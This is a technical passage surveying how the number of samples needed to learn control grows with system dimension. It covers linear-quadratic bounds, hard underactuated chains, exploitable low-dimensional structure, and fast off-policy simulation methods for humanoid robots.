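C is a constant that depends on the system, the cost function and the noise. For a given C, the number of trials grows only as n + m, because each trial measures n quantities at once. Going from six joints to seven therefore raises it by a sixth. The guarantee also depends on how the learner designs its controller. Dean and colleagues first bound the error in the estimated model, then choose a controller that stabilizes every system within that error of the estimate. In their simulation, controllers designed as if the estimate were exact often made the true system unstable, even with abundant data.

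A learner can also improve its controller while it operates the machine. Theorists then measure its regret, here counted as extra cost. The first bound, which Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári published in 2011, grew exponentially with dimension. Later authors reduced the growth to polynomial, and Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the best possible regret over T steps is of order

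$$\sqrt{m^2 n T},$$

apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the system. Dividing by T gives the average extra cost per step, and holding that average at a set level requires a number of steps proportional to m<sup>2</sup>n. For the arm this product is 432. The best earlier bound, by Mania and colleagues, has (n + m)<sup>3</sup> in its place, which is 5,832.

Simple exploration reaches this optimum. The learner follows the best controller for its current estimate, adds a little random noise to the inputs, and re-estimates A and B at doubling intervals. In finite problems, such exploration can take a number of steps exponential in the horizon, because the informative states may be hard to reach. In a linear system, every state provides information about the same A and B, so the learner doesn't need to seek out particular states.

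The learner nonetheless has to add some noise to its inputs. If it always applied u = Kx, the inputs would depend entirely on the state, and the learner could not separate the effect of A from that of B. Changing B by any matrix Δ and A by −ΔK would leave the behaviour the same, because the two changes cancel. Noise of variance σ<sup>2</sup> makes the two effects distinguishable, but causes a performance loss proportional to σ<sup>2</sup>T over the whole run. The remaining estimation error causes a loss proportional to 1/σ<sup>2</sup>. The total loss is smallest when σ<sup>2</sup> is about 1/√T, and both losses are then of order √T.

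### Underactuated systems

Both bounds multiply the power of n by a constant that depends on the system. If that constant stays moderate as systems get larger, the control theorists' case is as strong as the count of 216 suggests. But Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that the constant grows exponentially with n for some systems. These systems are underactuated, meaning they have fewer inputs than state quantities, so the inputs move some quantities only indirectly.

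The relevant measure is the controllability index κ, roughly the number of steps an input needs to reach the most remote part of the state. Formally, it is the smallest k for which the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} B & AB & A^2B & \cdots & A^{k-1}B \end{bmatrix}$$

has rank n. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state in one step, those of AB are the directions the same push reaches one step later, and so on. Rank n means that together these directions cover the whole state space. Each block adds at most m directions, so κ is at least n/m. If an arm has a motor in every joint, the torques change the speeds and the speeds change the angles, so κ = 2 however many joints it has. A pole balanced on a motorised cart has four state quantities and one input, so κ = 4.

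A row of n quantities in which the input moves only the last one shows why a large index can make learning hard. Each quantity passes a fraction μ of its value to the one before it, and the first quantity drifts unless the controller holds it in place. Tsiamis and colleagues compare two such systems that differ only in the sign of the final link, so that raising the second quantity pushes the first up in one system and down in the other. No controller stabilises both, so the learner has to find out the sign. An input of size 1 shrinks to μ<sup>n</sup> by the time it affects the first quantity, which is also subject to noise of size 1, so detecting the effect takes on the order of 1/μ<sup>2n</sup> samples.

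Their theorem covers every algorithm and every way of choosing inputs of limited strength. For systems whose links pass on at least a fraction μ, where μ is below 1, the number of steps N must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\mu)^2}{2\,\sigma_u^2\,\mu^{2\kappa}}\,\ln\frac{1}{3\delta},$$

where σ<sub>u</sub><sup>2</sup> is the permitted average squared input. The table evaluates this limit for μ = 0.5, inputs of average squared size 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure. It applies to the worst system with the given index, so a particular pole and cart may be much easier.

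| System | n | m | Unknown numbers | Index κ | Steps needed for the worst system with that index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-joint arm, a motor in every joint | 12 | 6 | 216 | 2 | 4 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 61 |
| Row of 12 quantities, one input | 12 | 1 | 156 | 12 | 4.0 million |
| Row of 20 quantities, one input | 20 | 1 | 420 | 20 | 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

The arm and the row of 12 have the same state dimension, and the row has fewer unknown numbers, yet its limit is a million times higher. At 50 steps a second, the limit for the row of 20 is about 165 years.

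Tsiamis and colleagues also proved an upper bound that is exponential only in κ and otherwise polynomial in n, so the number of samples stays polynomial in n if κ grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This narrows the control theorists' claim to systems in which inputs reach every quantity within a few steps. The hard examples rely on disturbances that directly affect only some of the quantities, and the paper left open whether similar examples exist when disturbances directly affect all of them.

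Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, had found the same pattern for the simpler task of estimating A. They proved that for some systems any method needs at least

$$\frac{4^{\,n-3}}{3\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

steps to estimate A within ε. For n = 12, ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is about 26 million steps. Larger inputs would reduce the number, but they would have to grow exponentially with n, and motors have a maximum torque.

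They also simulated a chain with different numbers of inputs, averaging over 1,000 runs. The number of samples grew exponentially with n when only the last quantity had an input, and also when a second input was added halfway along. With an input at every other quantity, so that κ = 2, the growth was polynomial. In these experiments, adding inputs reduced the number of samples even though each input added a column of unknown numbers to B.

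#### Chains of integrators

Learning can require many samples even when the signal does not fade. In a chain of integrators, each quantity adds up the next one over time. A ball on a tilting beam is approximately such a chain near balance, because the motor torque changes the beam's turning speed, which changes its angle, which changes the ball's speed, which changes its position.

Suppose that each quantity in a chain of four adds the next one to itself at every step, with no scaling, and that the controller pushes the last quantity from 0 to 1 and then does nothing. The last quantity stays at 1. After 50 more steps, the third is 50, the second is 1,225 and the first is 19,600. With one more link, the first would be 230,300. Any random input that the learner adds to gather information therefore grows into a large disturbance, and the control cost grows with the square of that disturbance.

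Tsiamis and colleagues built a hard problem from this effect by placing a chain of integrators beside a separate, harmless quantity with its own input. The learner does not know whether the separate input also leaks slightly into the chain. Testing it means using it, and if there is a leak, the test shakes the whole chain. They proved that for large T the regret of any learner is at least

$$\frac{2^{(\kappa-1)/2}}{4\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{T}$$

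on some system with index κ. Setting aside the slow factor √n, each further link doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given average extra cost. This result holds even when noise shakes every quantity. It does not contradict the rate √(m<sup>2</sup>nT) of Simchowitz and Foster, which leaves out the constants that grow exponentially here.

In a simulation by Tsiamis and Pappas, a pure chain of integrators seemed to need only polynomially many samples for estimating A, because its instability amplifies the inputs, which makes their effects easier to see. They did not prove this, and their numerical results became unreliable for systems with more than nine state variables. Amplification may make a system easier to estimate but the experiments harder to run.

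### Easy to identify, hard to stabilize

Noise that disturbs every state variable can compensate for the fading signal, letting the learner estimate A and B from polynomially many samples. Even then, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* that finding a stabilising controller can take exponentially many samples.

Their system again has an input at one end of a chain and an unstable quantity at the other. Left alone, the unstable quantity grows by a factor r > 1 at each step, and each link passes on a factor v, with v less than (r − 1)/2. The input may also have a small direct effect b on the unstable quantity. They compare a system with b = 0 to one with b equal to

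$$2\left(\frac{2v}{r-1}\right)^{n},$$

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The two systems are almost identical, yet no single gain matrix K stabilises both. Because the chain passes on so little of the input, a controller has to use very large gains to hold the unstable quantity. Those gains multiply the tiny direct effect until it becomes large enough to destabilise the system.

The learner therefore has to measure b with exponentially fine accuracy, and the number of samples grows at least as ((r − 1)/2v)<sup>2n</sup>. For r = 3 and v = 0.5, each added quantity multiplies this lower bound by four. A machine with these values is violently unstable. At 50 steps a second, a deviation that triples at every step grows 243-fold in a tenth of a second. For milder instability, the proof applies only if the links are correspondingly weaker.

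Zeng and colleagues checked this in a simulation in which b was the only unknown number. The learner estimated b by least squares and computed a controller as if the estimate were exact. They ran 200 experiments for each dimension n and recorded how long a run had to be for at least 90 per cent of the controllers to stabilise the system. This length grew exponentially with n, whereas counting unknown numbers would have predicted no growth. The count of 216 for the arm leaves out how precisely the learner must know each number, and the precision needed can depend on dimension.

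#### Counting unstable modes

Most large systems are stable in most directions, so a controller may only need to deal with the few unstable modes, which are patterns of motion that grow by themselves, such as the fall of a pole. According to *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025), identifying all the dynamics takes on the order of n samples, where n is the dimension of the state. The paper studies whether a learner can stabilise a system with a number of samples that does not depend on n.

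*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) presents a method that first learns the directions of the unstable modes, then learns a controller for only those modes. It needs on the order of ℓ<sup>2</sup>m samples, where ℓ is the number of unstable modes and m is the number of inputs. For a system with 100 state quantities, 2 unstable modes and 3 inputs, ℓ<sup>2</sup>m is 12, while the full system has 10,300 unknown numbers. The expression omits constants that depend on the system. The chain of Zeng and colleagues has one unstable mode and one input, so ℓ<sup>2</sup>m is 1 at any length, yet the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length.

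### Low-dimensional structure in nonlinear systems

Most machines are nonlinear, and a car moves differently on gravel than on asphalt. Giving each region of the state space its own simple model can keep the number of unknowns small. *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, by Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues, assumes that every state belongs to one of a few known types, such as highway or small road. Within a type, each action shifts the state by a fixed amount plus random noise, so the learner estimates one average shift and one noise pattern for each pair of type and action.

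Their sample bound grows as n<sup>8</sup>, so tripling the state dimension n from 4 to 12 multiplies it by 6,561, whereas the number of grid cells grows by a factor of 26 billion. The worst-case computing time is still exponential in n, because the planner they analyse divides the state space into a grid. They tested the method on a simulated drive to work built from real car trajectories and on a small robot car crossing varied terrain.

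#### The states that a trained policy reaches

A policy may also visit only a thin part of the state space. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, proved a bound on how thin that part is for policies that are neural networks trained by gradient steps. The states such policies reach within a short time from a given start lie near a surface of dimension at most

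$$2m + 1,$$

where m is the number of action quantities, however many state quantities there are.

The number is a count of the directions in which the state can move over a short time. Each action moves the state in one direction, which gives m directions. The effect of each action also changes as the state moves, which adds at most m more. The remaining direction is the motion the system would make with no action. The theorem leaves out higher-order changes, which shrink as the cube of the elapsed time.

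The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and that each action enters the equations of motion in proportion to its size. The policy is a two-layer network whose width tends to infinity, and training changes only the first layer, in very small steps. Training also uses exact gradients of the true value of each action, which no real learner has. Under these conditions the network is almost linear in its weights, which limits the policies that training can produce.

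Tiwari and colleagues trained policies with one hidden layer on four robots simulated in MuJoCo, recorded the states the policies visited, and estimated the dimension of this set of states from the distances between neighbouring points. All four estimates were below 2m + 1 and far below the number of state quantities. They also tested a chain of integrators with one input and between 3 and 10 state quantities. A suitable sequence of inputs can drive this system to any state, but the states reached by 1,000 randomly drawn network policies formed a set of dimension at most 3.

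The theorem gives no reduction for an arm with a motor in every joint. Such an arm has n = 2m, so the bound of 2m + 1 exceeds the full dimension. For the six-joint arm, the bound is 13 and the state dimension is 12. The bound is useful only for systems with more than two state variables per input, which include the underactuated systems that can be hardest to learn in the linear theory.

Even where the bound reduces the dimension, it does not give a sample count. For a simulated cheetah with 18 state quantities and 6 motors, the bound is 13. Dividing each dimension into 20 cells gives 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> cells for a 13-dimensional surface, compared with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the full space. A learner that treated the cells as unrelated would still need far too many samples. The learner also has to find the surface, which shifts as the policy changes.

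Some evidence suggests that learners can exploit the structure anyway. Tiwari and colleagues replaced one layer in each network of a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), with a layer designed for data that lie on several low-dimensional surfaces. Averaged over 16 runs, the modified version earned higher returns on four simulated tasks involving four-legged bodies with many joints. The standard version failed to learn the two tasks that involve a dog.

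#### Compressing what the network computes

In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) studied a different question, which is how many numbers a trained network needs internally. They inserted a bottleneck into standard algorithms. The network's encoder turns the state into several hundred features, and a fixed random projection with perpendicular directions reduces these to k numbers. Only those k numbers reach the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate values.

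Performance recovered to the level of the unmodified network once k passed a small threshold. On classic control tasks, such as swinging up a two-link pendulum, k = 2 was enough, while k = 1 failed or did clearly worse. On a simulated humanoid with k = 8, the width of the encoder made little difference. A bottleneck of 24 slightly improved results for a single policy that learned ten robot-arm tasks.

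They also proved that the bottleneck loses nothing if the best value function is a weighted sum of the encoder's features and k is at least the rank of the weight matrix. This rank cannot exceed the number of outputs, so k = 1 would suffice for the value function in an algorithm that estimates a single value for each state. Larger thresholds in the experiments probably arise because the policy uses the same k numbers and needs more of them.

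The finding is about features, not the state itself. The encoder still receives every state quantity and has to learn which combinations matter, and learning this may take most of the samples. A task could therefore have a two-dimensional solution that takes many samples to find.

### Problems that split into parts

Many large systems consist of smaller ones that interact only weakly. Theorists call a Markov decision process factored if the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the current ones. Suppose a system has 12 quantities, each divided into 20 cells, and the next value of each depends on three of the 12, possibly including itself. If the learner knows which three, it needs 12 tables of 8,000 rows for each action, or 96,000 rows per action, instead of one table with about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> rows. The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of quantities each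 one depends on, but only linearly with the total number of quantities.

A line of ten cars, each described by its speed and its gap to the car ahead, has about 10<sup>26</sup> joint states if each quantity is divided into 20 cells. But each car's next state depends only on its own gap and speed and those of the car ahead, which together have 160,000 combinations. If the cars are identical, they can share one table of these combinations, and each time step gives ten samples for it.

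These savings apply to learning the dynamics. Planning may still be a very large problem, even with an accurate factored model, because the best action for one car can depend on all the others. For example, braking early may prevent a queue behind it. The typed models of Brunskill and colleagues also reduce the number of samples needed, but planning with them can still require a lot of computation in the worst case.

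The learner may also have to discover which variables affect which others. Dean and colleagues describe a result by Bento and colleagues for linear systems whose transition matrix A is stable and has few non-zero entries. Least squares with a penalty on the size of A's entries can find which ones are non-zero from a single run.

#### Networks with local influence

The parts of a power grid or a large building form a network in which each part directly affects only its neighbours. If influence travels one link per step, a change r links away cannot alter the local reward for at least r steps. With a discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and 1, it therefore changes the local value by at most γ<sup>r</sup>/(1 − γ), so a controller could ignore everything beyond some distance. That distance is very long if discounting is the only source of decay. At γ = 0.998, the bound falls to a tenth of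 its maximum only after about 1,150 links.

The argument becomes useful when a disturbance also weakens as it spreads through the network. If each link passes on half of a disturbance, about 6 per cent remains after four links. Each controller then needs to learn only about its near neighbours, so the number of samples it needs depends on the size of its neighbourhood rather than the size of the network.

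Weak links also make the long chains of Tsiamis and colleagues so hard to learn. Whether weak links help or hurt depends on where the inputs are. When every part of the network has its own actuator, as when every room in a building has its own heater, the controllability index is small and weak links help, because the parts are nearly separate problems. But if one actuator has to stabilize an unstable part many links away, weak links make the information that the controller needs hard to detect.

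#### Variables that a learner can ignore

Theorists call a variable exogenous if the controller's actions don't affect it. Some exogenous variables, such as the speed of the car ahead, matter a great deal to the task, while others, such as the pattern of clouds in a robot's camera image, are irrelevant.

A controller can safely ignore a state variable that affects neither the reward nor the next value of any variable that matters. Future rewards then depend only on the remaining variables and the actions, so some best policy ignores that variable. In a linear controller, the best K gives it a weight of zero.

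A learner that does not know which variables are irrelevant can, in principle, find out with few samples. The number of samples needed to choose between M candidate explanations of the same data grows only with the logarithm of M. There are 495 ways to choose 4 relevant variables from 12, and 41 billion ways to choose them from 1,000. The natural logarithm rises only from about 6 to about 24, so the extra 988 variables roughly quadruple the number of samples needed to identify the relevant ones.

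This calculation assumes that the data already cover the relevant situations and that the learner can check every candidate, which takes a lot of computation for 41 billion subsets. A neural network trained by gradient steps does not search this way, so the number of samples it needs may grow much faster as irrelevant inputs are added. Experiments with distractor variables can test this.

### How sparse robot dynamics are

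The sparse-dependence assumption is popular in work on world models, which are learned models of a system's dynamics. In *Dynamic Sparsity* (AAAI 2026), Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on eight simulated robot tasks. They trained a policy for each task and recorded the states it visited. The simulator supplied the exact derivative of every next-state quantity with respect to every current one. A derivative that was zero in every recorded state indicated that the current quantity does not directly affect the next-state quantity.

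They found no such zeros in four of the eight tasks. In the other four, between 5.25 and 18.75 per cent of the state derivatives were always zero. No action derivative was always zero in any task.

| Task | State quantities | State derivatives always zero | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 8 | 0 of 64 | 0% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0 of 16 | 0% |
| Finger spinning an object | 6 | 0 of 36 | 0% |
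| Finger turning an object | 6 | 0 of 36 | 0% |
| Running cheetah | 18 | 17 of 324 | 5.25% |
| Running walker | 18 | 17 of 324 | 5.25% |
| Six-link swimmer | 16 | 30 of 256 | 11.72% |
| Two-joint reacher | 4 | 3 of 16 | 18.75% |

The non-zero counts would fit a system in which one or two quantities affect only themselves. One such quantity produces 17 zeros among 18 quantities and 3 among 4, and two produce 30 among 16. A runner's position along the track is probably one such quantity, because its legs work the same way wherever it is. If this is right, the sparsity that holds throughout a task removes only one or two quantities from the problem, a much smaller reduction than in the example where each quantity has three dependences.

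Pandaram and colleagues found much more sparsity in particular situations. About half of the derivatives are zero when the finger is not touching the object, and none are zero when it pushes the object. In the ball-in-cup task, sparsity is high while the string is slack and falls when the string tightens or the ball lies in the cup. These patterns usually last several steps before switching. A factored model of such a task would have to detect contact and change its list of dependences whenever the pattern switches.

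An ordinary neural network did not find these patterns by itself. Pandaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network to predict the next state, and its derivatives had several orders of magnitude fewer zeros than those of the true dynamics. Penalising non-zero derivatives produced more zeros but worse predictions.

Eight tasks are a small sample, and the states came only from trained policies. The test also counts extremely weak dependences, so a model that ignored them might still predict well. The tasks do not include networks of separate machines, such as lines of cars or power grids, where the physical layout limits which parts affect which others. Within a single robot, rigid links transmit every force to the rest of the body, so dense dependence is expected. This density does not weaken the count of 216 unknown numbers for the six-joint arm, because that count already allows every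 quantity to depend on every other.

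## The view that simulation and larger networks make high dimension affordable

Many engineers who train robots collect nearly all their samples in simulation, where a step takes little computing time and wears nothing out. They do not try to reduce the number of samples towards the 216 unknown numbers of the six-joint arm. A task that needs 50 million steps would keep one physical machine running for 11.6 days at 50 steps a second, even if it never stopped for repairs. A graphics card can simulate the same number of steps in far less time, and more cards reduce the time further. On this view, the number of samples may well grow with dimension, but as long as the growth is not exponential, engineers can handle it by adding hardware.

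### Parallel simulation

A simulator takes a robot's current state and motor torques and solves the equations of motion to get the next state. Graphics processors do the same calculation on many sets of numbers at once, so they can simulate thousands of copies of a robot together, each with its own posture and random actions. With 1,024 copies, every step of the simulator yields 1,024 samples. If each copy takes 50 actions per simulated second, the group collects 50 million samples in about 16 minutes of simulated time.

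The number of samples itself still depends on how much the learning program gets out of each one.

### Why reusing data matters more in high dimension

Most engineers who train robots in simulation use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy method. It collects a batch of steps with the current policy, improves the policy a little, then discards the batch and collects another. Simulators for a gripper or a four-legged robot are so fast that discarding the data hardly matters.

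A program can in principle reuse old steps by weighting each one by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the action taken in that step, but the weights become useless when there are many action quantities. If the new policy's average action differs from the old one's by half a standard deviation in each of k action quantities, n old steps carry about as much information as n/e<sup>0.25k</sup> fresh ones. A million old steps are then equivalent to about 135,000 fresh ones for an arm with 8 action quantities, and to about 100 for a humanoid with 37.

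Off-policy methods do not need these weights. They store past steps in a replay buffer and use them to train a second network, the critic, which estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. For a stored step with reward r and next state s′, the critic learns to predict

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′. The stored part of this formula is a physical fact that stays true however much the policy changes.

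The method's weakness is that the critic's training target contains the critic's own estimate. An error at one state passes to the states before it, and with γ = 0.99 a constant error at every step can grow a hundredfold. More dimensions make this worse, because more state-action pairs lie far from any stored data, and the policy shifts towards the actions the critic overrates. For years engineers kept off-policy training stable with small networks and many small updates, which made it slow.

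### FlashSAC

*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an off-policy method meant to be both fast and stable, based on soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. It collects data from 1,024 parallel copies of the simulation and keeps the latest 10 million steps, ten times the usual number. Its networks have 2.5 million parameters, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 million in standard off-policy methods. For every 1,024 new steps it makes only two updates, each on 2,048 stored steps, so it uses each step about four times on average.

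To keep the larger critic stable, FlashSAC limits the size of the network's weights, internal signals and gradients. For example, it rescales each weight vector to length one after every update. It also explores by holding each random disturbance usually for one or two steps and occasionally for up to 16, because disturbances that change at every step tend to cancel out before the robot has moved anywhere. When Kim and colleagues stopped holding disturbances across steps, learning slowed and final scores fell.

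FlashSAC was tested on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. Apart from the discount factor, its settings were the same for all tasks within each type of simulator, while the rival methods had settings tuned for each task. The table covers the tasks in which the controller receives measurements instead of camera images.

| Group | Tasks | Quantities observed | Action quantities | FlashSAC steps | PPO steps | Result |
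|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grippers and four-legged robots, parallel simulation | 15 | 14 to 235 | 6 to 12 | 50 million | 200 million | FlashSAC equal or slightly better |
| Robot hands and humanoids, parallel simulation | 10 | 69 to 310 | 16 to 37 | 50 million | 200 million | FlashSAC much better, in less time |
| Mostly humanoids, hands and a dog, one robot at a time | 40 | 3 to 376 | 1 to 39 | 1 million | 4 million | FlashSAC much better |

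In the two groups with parallel simulation, PPO's longer runs took about three times as much computation as FlashSAC's. FlashSAC therefore used about a third more computation per step but took a quarter as many steps. The simulators in the last group are slow, so Kim and colleagues made one update on 512 stored steps for every new step, and each step was used in about 512 updates. PPO did particularly badly in that group.

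FlashSAC was also tested on eight tasks that use camera images, where drawing each image slows the simulation. Within one million steps, it matched or beat two other off-policy methods, one of them designed for images.

A humanoid with 123 observed quantities has about 10<sup>160</sup> states if each quantity is divided into 20 cells. FlashSAC learned to make it walk from 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> samples, so the number of grid cells does not predict how many samples this task needs. This result does not contradict the worst-case bounds, because nobody proved that the learned policy is within a set error of the best one.

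The groups differ more in the number of action quantities than in the number of observed ones. The "low-dimensional" group includes a four-legged robot on rough ground with 235 observed quantities, while the "high-dimensional" group includes a humanoid on flat ground with only 69. In IsaacLab, one of the four parallel simulators, moving from flat to rough ground adds 187 observed quantities for each of the four robots tested on both, the number of points in a 17-by-11 map of ground heights. These describe the terrain and add no joints to control. The advantage of reusing data therefore seems to come from the number of joints to coordinate, and the comparison is much weaker evidence about the effect of the number of observed quantities.

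Kim and colleagues have direct evidence for one explanation. They trained FlashSAC for a million steps to turn a cube with a robot hand, then ran the final policy for another million steps. The stored training data covered a much broader range of cube positions and finger movements than the data from the final policy. An on-policy method trains only on the narrower kind of data at any one time.

In further tests on two hands and a humanoid, larger networks, larger batches and fewer updates all shortened training. Enlarging the buffer helped up to 10 million steps, but at 50 million learning slowed because the program drew recent, better data less often.

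They also trained policies for a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. With FlashSAC, it walked stably on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, compared with about 3 hours with PPO. Climbing real stairs took about 4 hours of training with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. However, the reward weights differed, because each method needed its own to work on the robot. The penalty for abrupt changes of action was 50 times as large for FlashSAC, and only PPO had a large penalty for falling. Part of the difference in training time may therefore come from the reward.

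### Humanoids that learn to walk in minutes

A few months earlier, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, had trained walking policies for two humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They used FastSAC and FastTD3, fast versions of two off-policy methods, and controlled all the joints. The simulated robots walked on rough ground under random pushes, and PPO learned much more slowly in these conditions. The policies then ran on the real robots. Seo and colleagues report training time but not the total number of simulated steps, so their result is only weak evidence about sample complexity.

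Several choices made the task easier to learn. The reward had fewer than ten terms, while many humanoid projects use more than twenty, and penalties for clumsy movement started small and grew as the robot stayed upright longer. Because the robot's body is symmetric, the program also added a left-right mirror image of the recorded steps, which provided extra data with almost no extra computation. The discount factor for walking was 0.97, equivalent to a horizon of about 33 steps.

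Seo and colleagues found that more updates per simulated step usually made training faster, whereas Kim and colleagues found that fewer did. Network size may explain the difference, since a large network trained on large batches learns more from each update, and the networks in Seo and colleagues' FastSAC and FastTD3 are about a tenth the size of those in Kim and colleagues' FlashSAC. The best number of updates also depends on how slow the simulator is. Seo and colleagues found that simulation was often the bottleneck on rough ground, where reusing data therefore helps more.

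Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to flow policies in *QF3*. These are networks that turn random noise into an action in a few small steps, and engineers often use them to learn from human demonstrations. In simulation, their G1 learned to follow a recorded dance for full 500-step episodes after about half an hour of training. An on-policy method for the same kind of network needed about ten times as much time and ten times as many steps, so here reusing data reduced the number of samples as well as the training time. The policy then followed a dance of about three minutes on the real robot without further training.

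*FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies humanoids with hands, which have up to 61 action quantities. Standard methods explore by adding independent noise to every joint. With dozens of joints, this noise upsets the robot's balance and produces little useful movement. FastDSAC instead has the network divide a fixed total amount of noise among the joints. On a basketball task, the network assigned up to eight times the average amount to the left thumb, which did not matter for the throw, and almost none to the legs and torso at the moment of impact. FastDSAC's final returns were about 1.8 times those of FastTD3 on that task and 3.5 times on a hard balancing task.

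### One set of dynamics for many tasks

Simulated samples also become cheaper if one set of them can serve several tasks. A humanoid's limbs obey the same physics whether it is walking, running or climbing stairs. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, argue that a program should therefore learn a single model of the dynamics and share it. Let d<sub>dyn</sub> be the number of samples needed to learn the dynamics and d<sub>rew</sub> the number needed to learn one task's reward. For K tasks, they compare

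$$N_{\text{separate}} \approx K\,(d_{\text{dyn}} + d_{\text{rew}}) \quad\text{and}\quad N_{\text{shared}} \approx d_{\text{dyn}} + K\, d_{\text{rew}}.$$

If learning the dynamics took 900,000 samples and learning each reward took 100,000, nine tasks would need 9 million samples if learned separately and 1.8 million if learned together. Each additional task adds only d<sub>rew</sub> samples, so the average per task approaches d<sub>rew</sub> as the number of tasks grows.

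The first formula describes a model-free program, which learns a policy directly, and assumes that the program can share nothing between tasks. Liu and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that tasks can require opposite actions in the same state, so improving the policy for one task can make it worse for another. A model of the dynamics avoids this conflict because turning left has the same effect in every task.

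EZ-M is a program that learns a model and plans with it. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, its average score on eight tasks rose as the number of tasks it learned together went from one to four to nine, with the total number of steps held fixed. In runs limited to a million steps, it matched or beat the best earlier results on 7 of 9 tasks without hands and 10 of 14 tasks with hands. It has 16 million parameters, while its strongest rival, a model-free program, has a billion. EZ-M's advantage here came from sharing data across tasks, and the rival's much larger network did not make up for it.

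However, the formulas overstate the reduction in samples. Liu and colleagues assume that learning the dynamics takes many more samples than learning a reward, citing theory in which a complete model takes on the order of S<sup>2</sup>A samples. Strehl, Li and colleagues showed in 2006 that a program learning only one task doesn't need a complete model, so the first formula overestimates the samples it needs. Sharing also requires the tasks to visit similar states. Data on walking, for example, are of little use for predicting how the body behaves when crawling.

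An experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests that the dynamics differ between tasks. EZ-M's model of the dynamics receives a label for the current task, and performance dropped when they removed the labels, which would be unnecessary if the dynamics were identical. The surroundings probably cause the difference, since one task has hurdles and another has stairs. EZ-M also did worse than its rival on a difficult sitting task, possibly because contact between parts of the robot's own body is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues expect less transfer between robots with different bodies, and they did not run the policies on a physical robot.

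### What scaling laws can predict

Engineers who use more hardware to collect more samples want to predict how much hardware a task will need. In language modelling, researchers predict the performance of large training runs from small ones using scaling laws, formulas fitted to how results change with the amount of computing. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, looked for similar formulas in reinforcement learning.

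Researchers trained an on-policy method on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and fitted formulas for the best batch size, learning rate and network size at a given amount of computing. In both games, the best way to use ten times the computing is to train a network that uses about 2.7 times as much computing per step on about 3.7 times as many steps. Extra computing should therefore go slightly more into samples than into network size.

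Average game scores did not follow a smooth formula, because scores can jump when a program learns a new skill. Zheng and colleagues therefore ranked the trained programs by an Elo score, as in chess, comparing each pair on the same set of game levels and counting the higher score as a win. The best Elo score rose by about 240 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax with each tenfold increase in computing, which means the larger run beat the smaller one on about 80 per cent of levels.

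Formulas fitted to small runs predicted the win rate to within about 6 percentage points at ten times the computation and about 11 points at a hundred times. The largest Craftax run reached 54.0 per cent of the maximum score, against a previous best of 20.6 per cent, but it used 135 billion steps, compared with 4 billion for the earlier program.

Neither game is a physical system, and the formulas do not contain the state dimension. An engineer can use them to predict the performance of a larger run from a series of small runs on the same task, but not to estimate how many more samples a six-joint arm needs than a two-joint arm. Even within Craftax the pattern broke once, when a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one as the program swapped one skill for another. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law covers all tasks.

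### When the simulator is wrong

Simulated samples help only if they accurately represent the real machine. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Simulator* (2018), Nan Jiang proved that, in the worst case, a simulator that is wrong about just one state-action pair can be useless if nobody knows which pair it is.

Suppose an arm chooses among 9 actions at each of five steps, and each of the 59,049 possible sequences ends in a different place. In the simulator, every sequence succeeds half the time. On the real arm, one sequence succeeds 60 per cent of the time, because the simulator is wrong about one final action. Even unlimited simulation cannot reveal which sequence it is. The engineer has to try each one on the real arm about a hundred times to see the difference, which takes roughly 6 million real episodes, as many as would be needed with no simulator.

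The example depends on the simulator's error making a good option look bad. If the error made a bad option look good, the learner would find it quickly. It would compute the best policy in simulation, try it on the real machine, see that the result was worse than predicted, correct the simulator at that point and compute a new policy. Each result that fell short of the prediction would reveal at least one wrong pair. The learner could stop as soon as a policy did as well as the simulator predicted, provided that the simulator never underestimated the best real policy, even when only partly corrected. Jiang showed that, under conditions of this kind, the number of real episodes depends on the number of wrong pairs and no longer on the number of states.

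Errors in a physical simulator are also rarely confined to one state-action pair. A simulator with the wrong friction in an elbow joint is wrong in a similar way at every elbow angle, so a few measurements can reveal the mistake. The dangerous errors are local, such as failing to model a cable that catches in only one posture.

#### Training on many simulators at once

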